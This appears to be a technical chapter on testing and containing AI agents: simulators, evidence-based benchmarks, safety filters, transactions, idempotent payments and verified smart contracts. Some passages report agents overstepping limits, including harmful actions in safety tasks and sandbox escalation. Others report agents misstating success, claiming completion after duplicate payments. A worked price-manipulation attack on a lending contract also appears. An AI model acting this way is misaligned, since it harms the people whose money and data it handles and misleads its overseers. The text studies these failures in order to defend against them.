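**Imitation by a language model** takes the least work to set up, because nobody has to program the tool. The language model is a learned world model used as a sandbox. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of this approach under favourable conditions. Seven models were given the complete current state, a tool call and the tool's own code, and were asked for the tool's reply and the new state. They got the state right at least 99 percent of the time when the call changed nothing, but 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something.

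The models often omitted side effects. A payment might change the balance, the invoice's status, the payment log and the daily total, and one missed update makes the new state wrong. For four of the models, when a call made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, the reply was still correct in 50 to 64 percent of cases. An agent would then read "payment successful" while the simulated balance stayed the same, and a later test of the €10,000 minimum would use the wrong balance. The models ran without their extended reasoning modes, which might have improved the results.

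Imitated tools can still be good enough to judge roughly whether a run succeeded. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model acting as judge identified 96.7 percent of successful runs with real tools and 91.3 percent with imitated ones. It identified 87.5 percent of failed runs in both cases.

### Scoring the final state and the trace

After a run, a program can compare the sandbox's database with a copy saved beforehand. Li, Choe and colleagues score agents this way. On their safety tasks, an agent scores up to 1 for doing the job without violations, 0 for doing nothing and as low as −1 for irreversible harm, such as sending confidential data to an outsider. With full instructions, the agents they tested completed 39 to 64 percent of ordinary tasks and took harmful actions in 7 to 33 percent of safety tasks.

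An agent can reach a correct final state by luck. Suppose the invoice agent copies an account number from an email without checking the supplier's portal, and the number happens to be right. The money reaches the supplier and the database shows no error, so the scoring program needs the trace to detect the mistake.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark for this problem with 656 invented cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2, and then notify the customer. Before the refund, it must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge, C1, and finding the same amount does not count as evidence about C2. The notification must contain the refund number that the refund tool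 returned.

An *evidence ledger* records each fact, the call that revealed it and the item it describes. For every action a, the case lists a set of requirements R(a), which the agent cannot see. The action is supported if

for every r in R(a), the agent established r before a.

This is a rule on the trace, like those Soteria enforces, but a program applies it after the run to grade the agent. The program also checks the tools, the arguments, the order of dependent actions and the resulting state. It accepts any valid way of getting the evidence, uses no language model and gives no partial credit.

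The cases come in five types:

- **Judgement (86 cases).** The agent decides whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action.
- **No action (175).** The agent must investigate and then leave everything unchanged. Refusing at once counts as a failure.
- **One action (131).** The agent must gather the evidence and then act once.
- **Chain (132).** Each action depends on the one before it.
- **Branching (132).** Some actions depend on others, and the rest can happen in any order.

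Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table shows the percentage of cases passed with the harness associated with each model:

| Model | All | Judgement | No action | One action | Chain | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 66.0 | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
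| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.4 | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.0 | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.7 | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |

Agents judge actions better than they perform them, which is a strong reason to run agents instead of questioning them. This gap persisted when judging and acting were tested on the same tasks. On 100 one-action cases, three combinations of model and harness recognised a valid action 95 to 99 percent of the time when given all the evidence, but succeeded only 28 to 52 percent of the time when they had to find the evidence and act themselves.

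Agents made most of their mistakes while investigating, before they took the action. In the one-action cases, 37 to 67 percent of the agents that tried to act did so before they had finished investigating. Agents that finished investigating before they acted succeeded at least 93 percent of the time in nine of the ten combinations. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable, and agents still acted in about half of the runs. When the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record, agents acted in only 14 to 23 percent of runs.

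A scoring program can be wrong too. When reviewers examined 300 of one program's verdicts on whether an action had enough support, they overturned 3 of 150 approvals and 2 of 150 rejections. Lin and colleagues warn against treating their results as safety certifications for deployed systems.

### Training a safety filter in a simulator

Developers can also use a simulator to train a safeguard to recognize actions that lead to problems later. Pandya and colleagues train a *safety filter* this way. It consists of a monitor that detects dangerous actions and a *fallback policy* that replaces them with safer ones.

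Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the bank balance minus €10,000. Let z be what the agent knows from its recent observations and actions. The *safety value* of z is

V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ].

In words, V is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, the agent can no longer avoid a violation. An action a that leads to state s′ and situation z′ has the value

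Q(z, a) = min( ℓ(s′), V(z′) ).

Suppose the company's account holds €16,000. The only money due in or out is €2,500 in wages, which will leave tomorrow whatever the agent does. If the agent pays an invoice for €4,200 today, the margin falls to €1,800, which satisfies the barrier condition with γ = 1. Tomorrow the margin falls to −€700. The payment's value is therefore min(1,800, −700) = −700. If the agent waits, the margin is €6,000 today and €3,500 tomorrow, so waiting has a value of 3,500. The filter therefore blocks the payment and makes the agent wait.

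Nobody can calculate V exactly for realistic tasks, so Pandya and colleagues use *reinforcement learning* to train a small language model to estimate Q. The model tries actions in the simulator, which returns the margin after each step, and training adjusts the estimates to fit the results. The filter lets an action through if its estimated Q is above zero and otherwise replaces it with the fallback policy's action. The same filter can protect different agents without retraining.

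In a simulated driving task, the trained model steered safely to the goal in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. GPT-4o succeeded in 31.7 percent. A filter with access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 85.2 percent and failed in 13.2 percent. In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under a $50 budget. The trained filter and GPT-4o each succeeded for seven of eight starting carts, and the small model without this training succeeded for five.

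The monitor approved too many unsafe driving actions. It flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which the fallback policy failed to recover, though it approved 99 percent of those from which the policy did recover.

The control theory guarantees safety only for an ideal filter. If V is exact, every action has one predictable result and the simulator matches reality, then a system that starts with V ≥ 0 can stay safe forever, by the same induction as for the water tank. Reinforcement learning only estimates V, so the guarantee is lost even inside the simulator. Uncertain results create another problem, because the training equation averages V over the possible next situations. A 90 percent chance of a €1,000 margin and a 10 percent chance of a €1,000 shortfall average out at €800, which counts as safe.

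The theory provides no information about how often the filter will fail outside the simulator unless someone can bound the difference between the simulated and real dynamics. Training can make this difference matter more. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents can learn a simulator's artefacts, then perform very well there and behave unpredictably in the real world. For example, if a simulated bank confirms every successful payment within a second, a filter might learn that a payment has failed if no confirmation arrives in that time. At a slower real bank, it could then recommend paying again.

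### Where sandboxes and production diverge

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a measure from robotics. If an agent π scores ψₛ(π) in simulation and ψᵣ(π) in reality, the gap is

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π).

An agent with a safe success rate of 90 percent in a sandbox and 70 percent in deployment has a gap of 20 percentage points. One cause of such gaps is that live data is more varied than test data. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5 to 28.5 percent when users wrote in Chinese instead of English. The models often understood the request but filled in Chinese values where the tool expected English ones.

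**Accounts, permissions and other users** are often missing. *MultiVerse* lists authentication and usage quotas among the features its services may omit. *CUA-Gym* uses stubs for notifications and sharing between accounts. In a sandbox without other users, no colleague can pay an invoice while the agent is reading it, so a test would miss the time-of-check to time-of-use weakness that Jiang and colleagues found in browser agents.

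Long-lived state is hard to imitate because testers usually restore the same starting point before each task, whereas a real account accumulates years of old invoices, expired permissions and half-finished payments. Scale also differs. *WebForge* (2026) reports that its generated shops have tens to hundreds of products, while a real one can have millions.

Real services also fail in ways their documentation does not mention. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 219 altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. One search for people at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results when the range was written "51,200". With the more natural "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit. The service had ignored the limit and reported success. An invoice system that ignored the filter "unpaid" would return invoices the company had already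 paid to the agent.

Whether a faulty request failed silently depended on how the vendor had stated the rule it broke. All 111 requests that broke a rule in a machine-readable description produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. Li, Guo and colleagues point out that a simulator built from documentation cannot reproduce this behaviour, because no documentation mentions that the service will ignore a value.

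Rate-limit errors can also be misleading. When requests came too fast, one vendor returned the code for a faulty request instead of the standard code for too many requests. An agent might then rewrite a payment that was correct.

Sandboxes that inject errors may therefore make agents look safer than they are. In *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which uses mock services, all eight models scored 100 percent for recovering from injected errors. When Li, Guo and colleagues had models work with live services, the models detected 12 percent of silent failures and repaired none. The two studies used different models and tasks, but an agent can only recover from an error it detects.

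Agents score much lower on live websites than in sandboxes, though the live setting does not explain all of the difference. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as making bookings and applying for jobs, on 144 real sites. Its software blocked the final request that would have placed the order or submitted the form. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 percent of the tasks, far below its scores on established sandbox benchmarks. Anti-bot systems and identity checks stopped many attempts. But the tasks also involved more form-filling than those in many earlier benchmarks, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cautions that a failure on a live site can reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limits. Because the final request was blocked, the test also could not show whether the site would have accepted it.

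When the tasks are the same, results from simulated and live environments can be close. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) ran 100 map tasks with live tools and again in a sandbox with stored or simulated replies. The results were broadly consistent, with slightly higher scores in the sandbox on several measures.

Some 2026 test environments also turned out not to be fully isolated, and Li, Choe and colleagues list sandbox escalation among the unsafe behaviours they observed.

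The best evidence that simulated tests can predict real performance comes from a study of a customer-service agent at the bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the agent, using 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones for each. The simulated and real scores were highly correlated, although four versions is a small sample. The team then used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model for the agent's successor. In a live trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person was 8.82 percentage points higher with the new model.

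The simulation helped the bank choose between agents, but every tool reply in it was made up. Alcobaça and colleagues state that it did not test the bank's back-end systems. For an invoice agent, those systems determine whether the money arrives.

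## The case for transactions: delaying and undoing effects

Safety depends less on predicting an agent's effects if software can delay or undo them. For example, a company can let its agent reorganise a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices without predicting every edit, provided that the agent works on a copy. When the agent finishes, the company can review the changes and either keep them or discard the copy. By contrast, the water tank's controller had to predict the next water level before it switched on the pump, because nobody can undo an overflow.

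A transaction makes real work provisional. The agent's changes become permanent at a *commit*, and an *abort* removes them.

### What a database promises

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traces the idea to contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or none of them. Engineers now expect four properties of a database transaction and abbreviate them as ACID. The `transfer` function from the small bank, which subtracts an amount from account a and then adds it to account b, needs all four:

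- *Atomicity* means that both balances change or neither does. If the computer crashes after the subtraction, the database uses its log of old values to restore account a.
- *Consistency* means that a transaction that starts in a state that satisfies the database's rules also ends in one. The total of all balances stays the same.
- *Isolation* means that other transactions never see half-finished work. Two simultaneous transfers have the same result as one after the other, so €100 cannot turn into €160.
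- *Durability* means that a committed transfer survives later crashes.

Engineers built this machinery mainly to cope with crashes, but it also undoes mistakes. Gray points out that a program can abort when its input looks wrong without extra overhead, because the mechanism for undoing changes is already there. He expected at least one transaction in 100 to fail because of bad data or missing authorisation, even on nearly perfect hardware.

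Gray also describes actions that no database can undo, such as dispensing cash or moving parts of an aeroplane's wing. He calls these *real* actions.

### Sagas and compensation

Isolation by locks works for a transfer that takes milliseconds, but an invoice may need a colleague's approval and take three days, and nobody else could use the account in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a long transaction into short ones that commit separately. Each step T has a compensation C. If the third step fails, the system runs

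T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁.

The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensations amend the part that did.

A saga gives up isolation, because other users see each step as soon as it commits. Suppose the agent reserves €4,200 in the company's ledger, and a colleague sees the lower balance and postpones another payment. The agent's task then fails, and a compensation releases the €4,200. The ledger is correct again, but the colleague's payment is late. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* therefore claims only that compensation establishes a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist if the original transaction had never run.

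Compensation also cannot repair a broken safety property. If the agent pays €7,000 from an account that holds €16,000, the balance falls to €9,000, which is below the account's €10,000 minimum. A refund restores the balance, but under Alpern and Schneider's definition nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Compensation can at most support the liveness property that every wrong payment is eventually refunded, and the company depends on the recipient to return the money.

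Steps within one task can differ in how reversible they are. In an example from *Atomix* (2026), a travel agent holds a refundable flight, reserves a hotel that charges for cancellation, and sends a confirmation email that nobody can unsend. A server can also crash halfway through the compensations. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few get it right when the server crashes. They recommend *durable execution*, software that records each completed step and makes sure the compensations run.

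### Cordon: one commit for a whole task

Agents edit files, run commands and send messages, but no single commit makes all these actions final together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction.

In their main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Every step looks routine, but the message could reveal the key, and a filter that sees only the message may be unable to tell it from a harmless one. Cordon handles the task like this:

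1. When the agent reads the logs, Cordon gives the result an identifier and records that it contains a secret.
2. When the agent writes the summary, Cordon records that the summary derives from the logs. The link remains even if the summary paraphrases the secret.
3. The note goes into *shadow state*, a private version of the agent's files. The agent can read the note back, but nobody else sees it.
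4. The Slack message goes into an *outbox*, together with its destination and a link to the results it derives from. Slack receives nothing yet.
5. A validator examines the files, the message, the chain from logs to summary to message, and the agent's permissions. If the destination is not authorised to receive anything derived from the secret, Cordon discards the shadow files and cancels the message.

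The commit rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

T is the task's transaction. Cₜ is the user's intent, the agent's authority, and the company's policy at commit time. E contains the external effects, W contains the local files the agent wrote, and D contains the local files it deleted. Cordon may commit only if the validator approves the task, every external effect is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore the local files.

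For the invoice agent, the same record would let the validator enforce the rule that account numbers must come from the supplier's portal.

This design guarantees that an abort restores the local files Cordon manages, and that no external effect leaves the outbox before validation. Neither guarantee requires a model of Slack or the bank. Both hold only if every effect passes through Cordon, so Chen, Dong and colleagues exclude cases such as a plug-in that contacts a server by itself.

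The design does not guarantee that the validator applies the right test. If a fraudster takes over a supplier's portal account and changes the bank details there, the account number still comes from the source the rule requires, so Cordon releases the payment.

Holding effects back also has a practical limit, because a payment in the outbox has no result yet. If the agent needs the bank's payment ID to mark the invoice as paid, it has to commit the payment first and finish the work in a second transaction. Waiting also leaves more time for the balance to change after the agent has read it.

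### Cordon's test results

Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

The comparison is less informative than these totals suggest. Each type of defence was tested on only its own five workflows, so the figure of 14 combines nine small results and does not show what several defences could achieve together. Every workflow also contained a violation, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 45 too. On ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, however, Cordon did not lower the agent's score, which rose from 87.5 to 90 percent on one and stayed at 100 percent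 on the other.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested rollback separately, with five scripted failures and no language model. Over 15 trials, Cordon restored the files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume every time. With Git, the usual tool for managing versions of code, the basic restore command left new files behind, and work could not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is quick partly because Cordon does much of the work beforehand, when it prepares the shadow files. The whole sequence of failure, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for Git's basic command.

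### A payment that times out

Suppose the validator approves a payment of €4,200 and the outbox sends it, but the bank does not answer. The request may have been lost, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and the bank will pay later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, so it cannot tell whether money has moved.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that an agent can pay twice even if it checks the bank's list of payments and tries again only if the payment is missing. Suppose the request has either been lost or will be carried out in an hour. For that hour, the agent sees a timeout and then a list without the payment in both cases, so it has no basis for acting differently. If it is certain to get a lost payment through within ten minutes, it must resend the request within ten minutes. It then also resends when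 the original is only late, and the supplier receives €8,400. The proof holds for any agent, however capable, if the bank does not recognise repeated requests and sets no limit on how late a payment may go out.

A known time limit solves the problem. If the bank guarantees that it carries out a request within 15 minutes or never, and its list of payments is at most 2 minutes behind, the agent can wait 17 minutes, check the list and safely resend the payment if it is missing. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

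The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The agent attaches the key, a unique label such as "invoice-2041", to the payment request and uses the same key whenever it resends the request. If the bank has no record of the key, it pays and stores the key with the result. If the key is already on record, the bank returns the stored result and does not pay again.

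| What happened to the original request | Resend without a key | Resend with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| It got lost | One payment | One payment |
| The bank paid, but the reply got lost | Two payments | One payment |
| It is still in a queue | Two payments | One payment |

Li proves that an agent causes exactly one payment if it keeps resending the request with the same key until it gets an answer. The bank pays at most once per key, and the agent does not stop until the bank has paid.

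The company cannot add this protection alone. Its own log shows that it sent a request, but only the bank's records show whether the bank acted on it. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models handle timeouts, likewise notes that preventing duplicates requires a receiver that makes repeated requests harmless. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list what a provider may have to supply:

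| What the bank offers | What the agent can then do |
|---|---|
| It recognises repeated keys for a stated period | Resend within that period |
| It reports past payments, with a stated delay | Confirm a payment that went through |
| It guarantees a latest time for carrying out a request | Wait, check and resend |
| It offers a way to reverse a payment | Request a reversal, which can itself time out |
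| None of these | Hand the case to a person |

### How agents handle uncertain outcomes

Li tested nine language models with simulated services for billing, email, social media and similar work, in 25,930 runs. The agents had instructions to perform each action exactly once. When only the reply got lost, six leading models checked before trying again, so their duplicate rate was only 0.5 percent. When the original request was still on its way, the rate was 56 percent. GPT-6 Astra did best on this fault, causing duplicates in 25 percent of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74 percent, because that fault produces no error message and the agent has no reason to check.

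In the original set-up, few of the services accepted keys. When Li changed the services so that every such action accepted one, the duplicate rate for four models fell from 28 to 4 percent. When a request was late and the agent resent it with its original key, none of 432 attempts caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second.

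Waiting was a poor substitute for keys when delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours. A program that waited up to an hour before checking produced exactly one action in 84 percent of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per run. A program that attached keys produced exactly one action in 94 percent of runs and took a minute and a half per run.

The leading models sometimes did worse when they could check whether an action had taken effect. They duplicated 28 percent of the actions they could look up reliably, but only 13 percent of those they could not look up at all, for which they usually asked a person. Ordinary software libraries can make duplication worse by resending failed requests before the agent learns of the failure. When Li imitated this behaviour, the share of runs in which each action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

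In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if it was later refunded, because the final balance alone may not show the error. *UndoBench* (2026), which measures how well agents recover from faults, also checks both the record of requests and the final state.

Zhu and colleagues built a controller for cases that remain uncertain. It keeps a list of every state that fits the evidence and allows an action only if the action is safe in all of them. After the invoice agent's timeout, the list would be "lost", "paid" and "in a queue". If up-to-date payment records don't show the payment, the controller can rule out "paid", but it still blocks resending without a key because the original may be in the queue.

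Zhu and colleagues tested four strategies for choosing among the permitted actions in 37 invented cases. Each strategy completed 28 cases with evidence of success, handed 6 to a person and left 3 unresolved. None caused a new violation. In one unresolved case the desired effect had in fact occurred, but the service offered no way to confirm it. The controller needs a list of each service's possible outcomes and delays, which is a small dynamics model. They acknowledge that the list contains much more information than providers normally publish.

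### Automatic compensation

The order of an agent's steps emerges only as it works, so developers cannot easily write a saga for it in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, build the saga from a log instead:

1. RAC records each tool call with its inputs and its result.
2. If a call fails, RAC tries again when the error looks temporary. Otherwise, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
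3. If that fails too, RAC goes backwards through the log. For each completed call it finds a compensation, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", takes the booking reference from the log and runs the compensation.
4. RAC adds a summary to the agent's context, so that the agent can carry on from the restored state.

Developers can specify the pairs of tools. Otherwise, a language model has to find them, and a mistake could leave an effect in place or reverse the wrong one.

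If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as practical, because a print command has no "unprint" and raising an error for every such tool would interrupt a lot of harmless work. But the most harmful actions often have no compensation either. If the invoice agent emails the payroll file to an outsider and a later step fails, RAC skips the email as if it had changed nothing. A more cautious design would treat every tool without a compensation as irreversible until a developer marks it as harmless. Perera and colleagues suggest letting users decide, but leave this to future work.

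RAC succeeded on 97 to 100 percent of customer-service tasks but did worse on a test of rollback itself. The agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. An ordinary agent instructed to clean up after itself failed all six runs. These are too few runs to estimate a success rate, but RAC's four failures show that it does not guarantee a clean rollback.

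A compensation is also a tool call, and it can time out like any other. If the invoice agent requests a refund and gets no answer, it faces the same uncertainty as with the payment.

### When a rollback still makes sense

Restoring an earlier state can make an agent's work contradictory, even when the rollback is technically possible. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that reads three people's calendars and proposes times in one subtask, then sends invitations for one of those times in another. If the calendar data turns out to have been out of date, the software can roll back the first subtask and run it again, but the invitations have already been sent and may name a time that is no longer among the proposals.

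DART therefore applies four tests before it accepts a point in a subtask as a place to return to:

- The software can tell exactly which run of the subtask failed.
- The work up to that point is complete enough for later steps to use.
- Starting again from there repeats only that subtask.
- The developers' policy allows a rollback past the effects that the subtask has already had.

Before restoring anything, DART also checks whether any later, committed work used the subtask's output. In the calendar example, later work had used it, so DART blocks the rollback. It would also block a rollback if the invoice agent tried to redo its account lookup after paying the account.

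Yang and colleagues examined 47 recovery attempts, of which DART allowed 35 and blocked 12. They judged none of the 35 rollbacks unsafe and none of the 12 blocks unnecessary. Even if the 35 were a random sample, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could be as high as 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The tests also depend on people reviewing the possible restore points in advance and on failures that the software can detect. If a bank accepted a payment to the wrong account without an error, no recovery would start.

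When DART blocks a local rollback, it reruns the whole task instead, which Yang and colleagues describe as safe but wasteful. Rerunning is safe only if repeating the task's effects does no harm. On a second run, the scheduling assistant could send another set of invitations, and the invoice agent could pay the supplier again unless the bank recognises the key.

### Effects that nothing reverses

Deleting a message does not undo a leak once an outsider has read the secret in it. Sometimes the company can make the secret worthless. For example, it can cancel a leaked API key and issue a new one, which prevents further misuse but does not undo what someone has already done with the old key. The company has no similar fix for the salaries in a leaked payroll file. Money that a fraudster has already withdrawn may be just as hard to recover, and no bank can recall a settled blockchain payment.

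An agent can disclose a secret just by reading a web page. If the address it requests contains the API key, the website's owner receives the key. Cordon's definition of an external effect therefore includes network requests as well as messages.

A transaction can only delay effects like these. The company gets a last chance to stop the payment or the message, but it must again rely on a prediction, such as who will receive the money at that account number. Delay still helps if the agent leaves irreversible steps until last. The invoice agent can update its copy of the ledger, check the account and get a colleague's approval before it pays, so if any of these steps fails, no money has been sent.

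This order protects a task with one irreversible effect. But if the agent must both pay the supplier and email a confirmation, no single commit covers the bank and the mail server. If the agent pays first, the email may fail, and if it sends the email first, the email may confirm a payment that never happens. The company has to choose which failure to risk, and a missing email is easier to fix.

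## Payments, smart contracts and markets

Finance contains both the easiest and the hardest cases for a safety certificate. Ledgers are the easiest because they follow exact, written rules. A payment of €400, for example, lowers one balance by €400 and raises another by the same amount. Prices are the hardest because they depend on what other people decide to buy and sell, which no set of rules determines.

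### What a spending limit guarantees

Suppose the company lets its invoice agent send at most €500 per payment and €5,000 per day. Let s be the amount the agent has sent so far today. A runtime monitor allows a payment of amount a only if

0 < a ≤ 500 and s + a ≤ 5,000,

and then adds a to s. The total starts at zero and no permitted payment takes it above €5,000, so it never exceeds €5,000. This holds even if an attacker controls the agent, and the proof assumes nothing about suppliers or the economy. If every payment went to a fraudster, the company would lose at most €5,000 in a day and €150,000 in 30 days, apart from bank fees.

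The daily limit provides most of the protection. With only the €500 limit per payment, the agent could pay a €4,200 invoice in nine parts, or empty the account through repeated payments.

As with any monitor, the guarantee fails if the agent can get around the limit, for example with a company card, a direct debit or a second API key. The limit is therefore safest at the bank, because all of these payments go through it.

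To count payments correctly, the monitor must also check and update s in a single step. Otherwise, two simultaneous payments could both pass on the same old total, like the two transfers that turned €100 into €160. It must count each payment on submission, because a slow bank may confirm one payment only after the agent has sent several more. Where the network can deliver a request twice, the bank must also recognise idempotency keys. The definition of "day" matters too, because if the limit resets at midnight, the agent can send €5,000 at 23:59 and another €5,000 at 00:01.

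### Why trading losses are harder to bound

Now suppose the agent trades shares with €5,000. If it buys shares outright, it can lose at most €5,000 plus fees, because a share price can't fall below zero. This bound needs no model of the market either, but it disappears once the agent borrows:

| What the agent does | Price change | Loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys €5,000 of shares outright | Falls 20% | €1,000 | €5,000 |
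| Puts down €5,000 and borrows €45,000 to buy €50,000 of shares | Falls 20% | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Borrows €5,000 of shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less | Triples | €10,000 | No limit |

Most investors also want a tighter bound on their losses than the whole investment, such as a maximum loss of €500. The usual tool is a *stop-loss order*, an instruction to sell once the price has fallen by a set amount, here 10 percent. It limits the loss to €500 only if somebody is willing to buy at that price. If bad news arrives overnight and the shares open 40 percent lower, the order sells them at the new price and the agent loses €2,000. A proof of the €500 bound would have to assume that prices move in small steps and that buyers are always present, neither of which the agent's software can enforce.

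### Smart contracts and the Ethereum virtual machine

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its own code. On Ethereum, anyone can read a contract's compiled code and stored data. Every computer in the network runs that code by the same rules, which define the *Ethereum virtual machine* (EVM). The code of many contracts also cannot be changed after deployment. An engineer verifying a contract therefore has the exact transition function and current state, neither of which the invoice company can get from its bank.

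Researchers have written several formal semantics for the EVM. *Formal and Executable Semantics of the Ethereum Virtual Machine in Dafny* (2023) describes one called KEVM as probably the most advanced at the time. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, uses a newer one written in Lean, which passes all 34,205 official test cases for the rules in force since May 2025. The method has three steps:

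1. An untrusted program reads the contract's bytes and proposes a structure for them, with branches, loops and function calls.
2. Lean's proof checker compares this structure with the bytes instruction by instruction and rejects any mismatch.
3. General theorems carry whatever engineers prove about the structure over to the bytes.

One of the contracts is WETH9, which holds about 2.16 million ether, Ethereum's currency. It gives each depositor a token called WETH for every ether they put in. Let E be the contract's ether and B₁, B₂ and so on the holders' WETH balances. The invariant is

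B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ E.

The contract always has enough ether to pay back every holder's balance. A deposit raises the contract's ether and the total of the balances by the same amount, and a transfer between holders changes neither. A withdrawal lowers the holder's balance before sending the ether, so a recipient that calls the contract again during the payment can't withdraw the same ether twice.

Baek proved that the invariant still holds after any valid sequence of blocks, no matter how other contracts call WETH9. The theorem assumes that the starting state satisfies the invariant and that the storage locations the contract computes with a hash function don't collide. Baek proved the first assumption for a newly deployed contract but did not check it against the live contract's storage.

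A contract that rejected every call would also satisfy the invariant, just as an idle agent breaks no rules. Baek therefore proved that an ordinary holder's withdrawal succeeds and gave an exact formula for the *gas* it uses, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. The formula matched the gas used in all 3,748 real withdrawals checked. The theorem covers what happens when the network executes the withdrawal, but does not guarantee that a block will include it.

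Baek's other cases include a failure that a proof about source code would have missed. On 30 July 2023, attackers took about $37 million from three trading pools that shared one contract on the exchange Curve. The source code specified a single lock across all functions that move money, but a faulty compiler gave each function its own. An attacker could start a withdrawal, call the deposit function before the withdrawal finished, and receive new shares from a pool that was only half updated. Baek reproduced this mechanism on the vulnerable bytecode and proved that the lock prevents it in a version built with a corrected compiler.

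AI agents wrote the proofs in fifteen days under Baek's direction, building on existing tools. According to Baek, it was harder to know that the theorems expressed what was intended than to write the proofs.

### Correct contracts and manipulated prices

An invariant about a contract's accounting can hold while its users lose money. One example is Uniswap V2, an exchange whose code runs in more than 524,000 trading pools. Each pool holds reserves of two tokens, and a trader puts in one token and takes out the other. Ignoring a 0.3 percent fee, each trade leaves the product of the two reserves unchanged. A pool with 10 ether and 20,000 dollar tokens has a product of 200,000 and prices ether at 20,000 / 10 = $2,000.

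Let r₀ and r₁ be the reserves and T the number of shares that the pool has issued to the people who supplied them. Baek proved that, while shares exist and the exchange takes no cut for itself,

√(r₀ × r₁) / T

never decreases. The theorem assumes that the two tokens, which are separate contracts, do not report unexplained drops in the pool's balances.

Baek warns that this measure is not market value. Suppose ether falls to $500 on other markets. Traders sell ether to the pool until its price matches, which happens at 20 ether and 10,000 dollars. The product is still 200,000, so the measure has not fallen, but the pool is now worth $20,000 instead of $40,000. If the suppliers had kept their tokens out of the pool, they would have $25,000.

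Manipulation can exploit correct code more directly. Many contracts need outside facts such as prices, which they get from a *price feed*. Suppose a lending contract uses this pool as its price feed and lends up to half the value of any ether that a borrower deposits. An attacker with $20,000 and 10 ether, worth $40,000 in total, could proceed like this:

1. The attacker pays $20,000 into the pool and takes out 5 ether. The pool now holds 5 ether and 40,000 dollars, so its price is $8,000.
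2. The attacker deposits the other 10 ether with the lender, which values them at $80,000 and lends $40,000.
3. The attacker sells the 5 ether back to the pool for $20,000, and the price returns to $2,000.
4. The attacker keeps the $60,000 and never repays the loan. The lender is left with ether worth $20,000.

Both contracts executed their code exactly. A proof that the lender never lends more than half the reported value would hold at every step. When it makes a loan, the lender is covered only if the reported price is at most twice the real one, and its code cannot establish that. Uniswap also records running totals from which other contracts can calculate an average price over time, which reduces the effect of a brief distortion. Baek proved that these totals add up correctly, but they still give a wrong average if the prices were manipulated.

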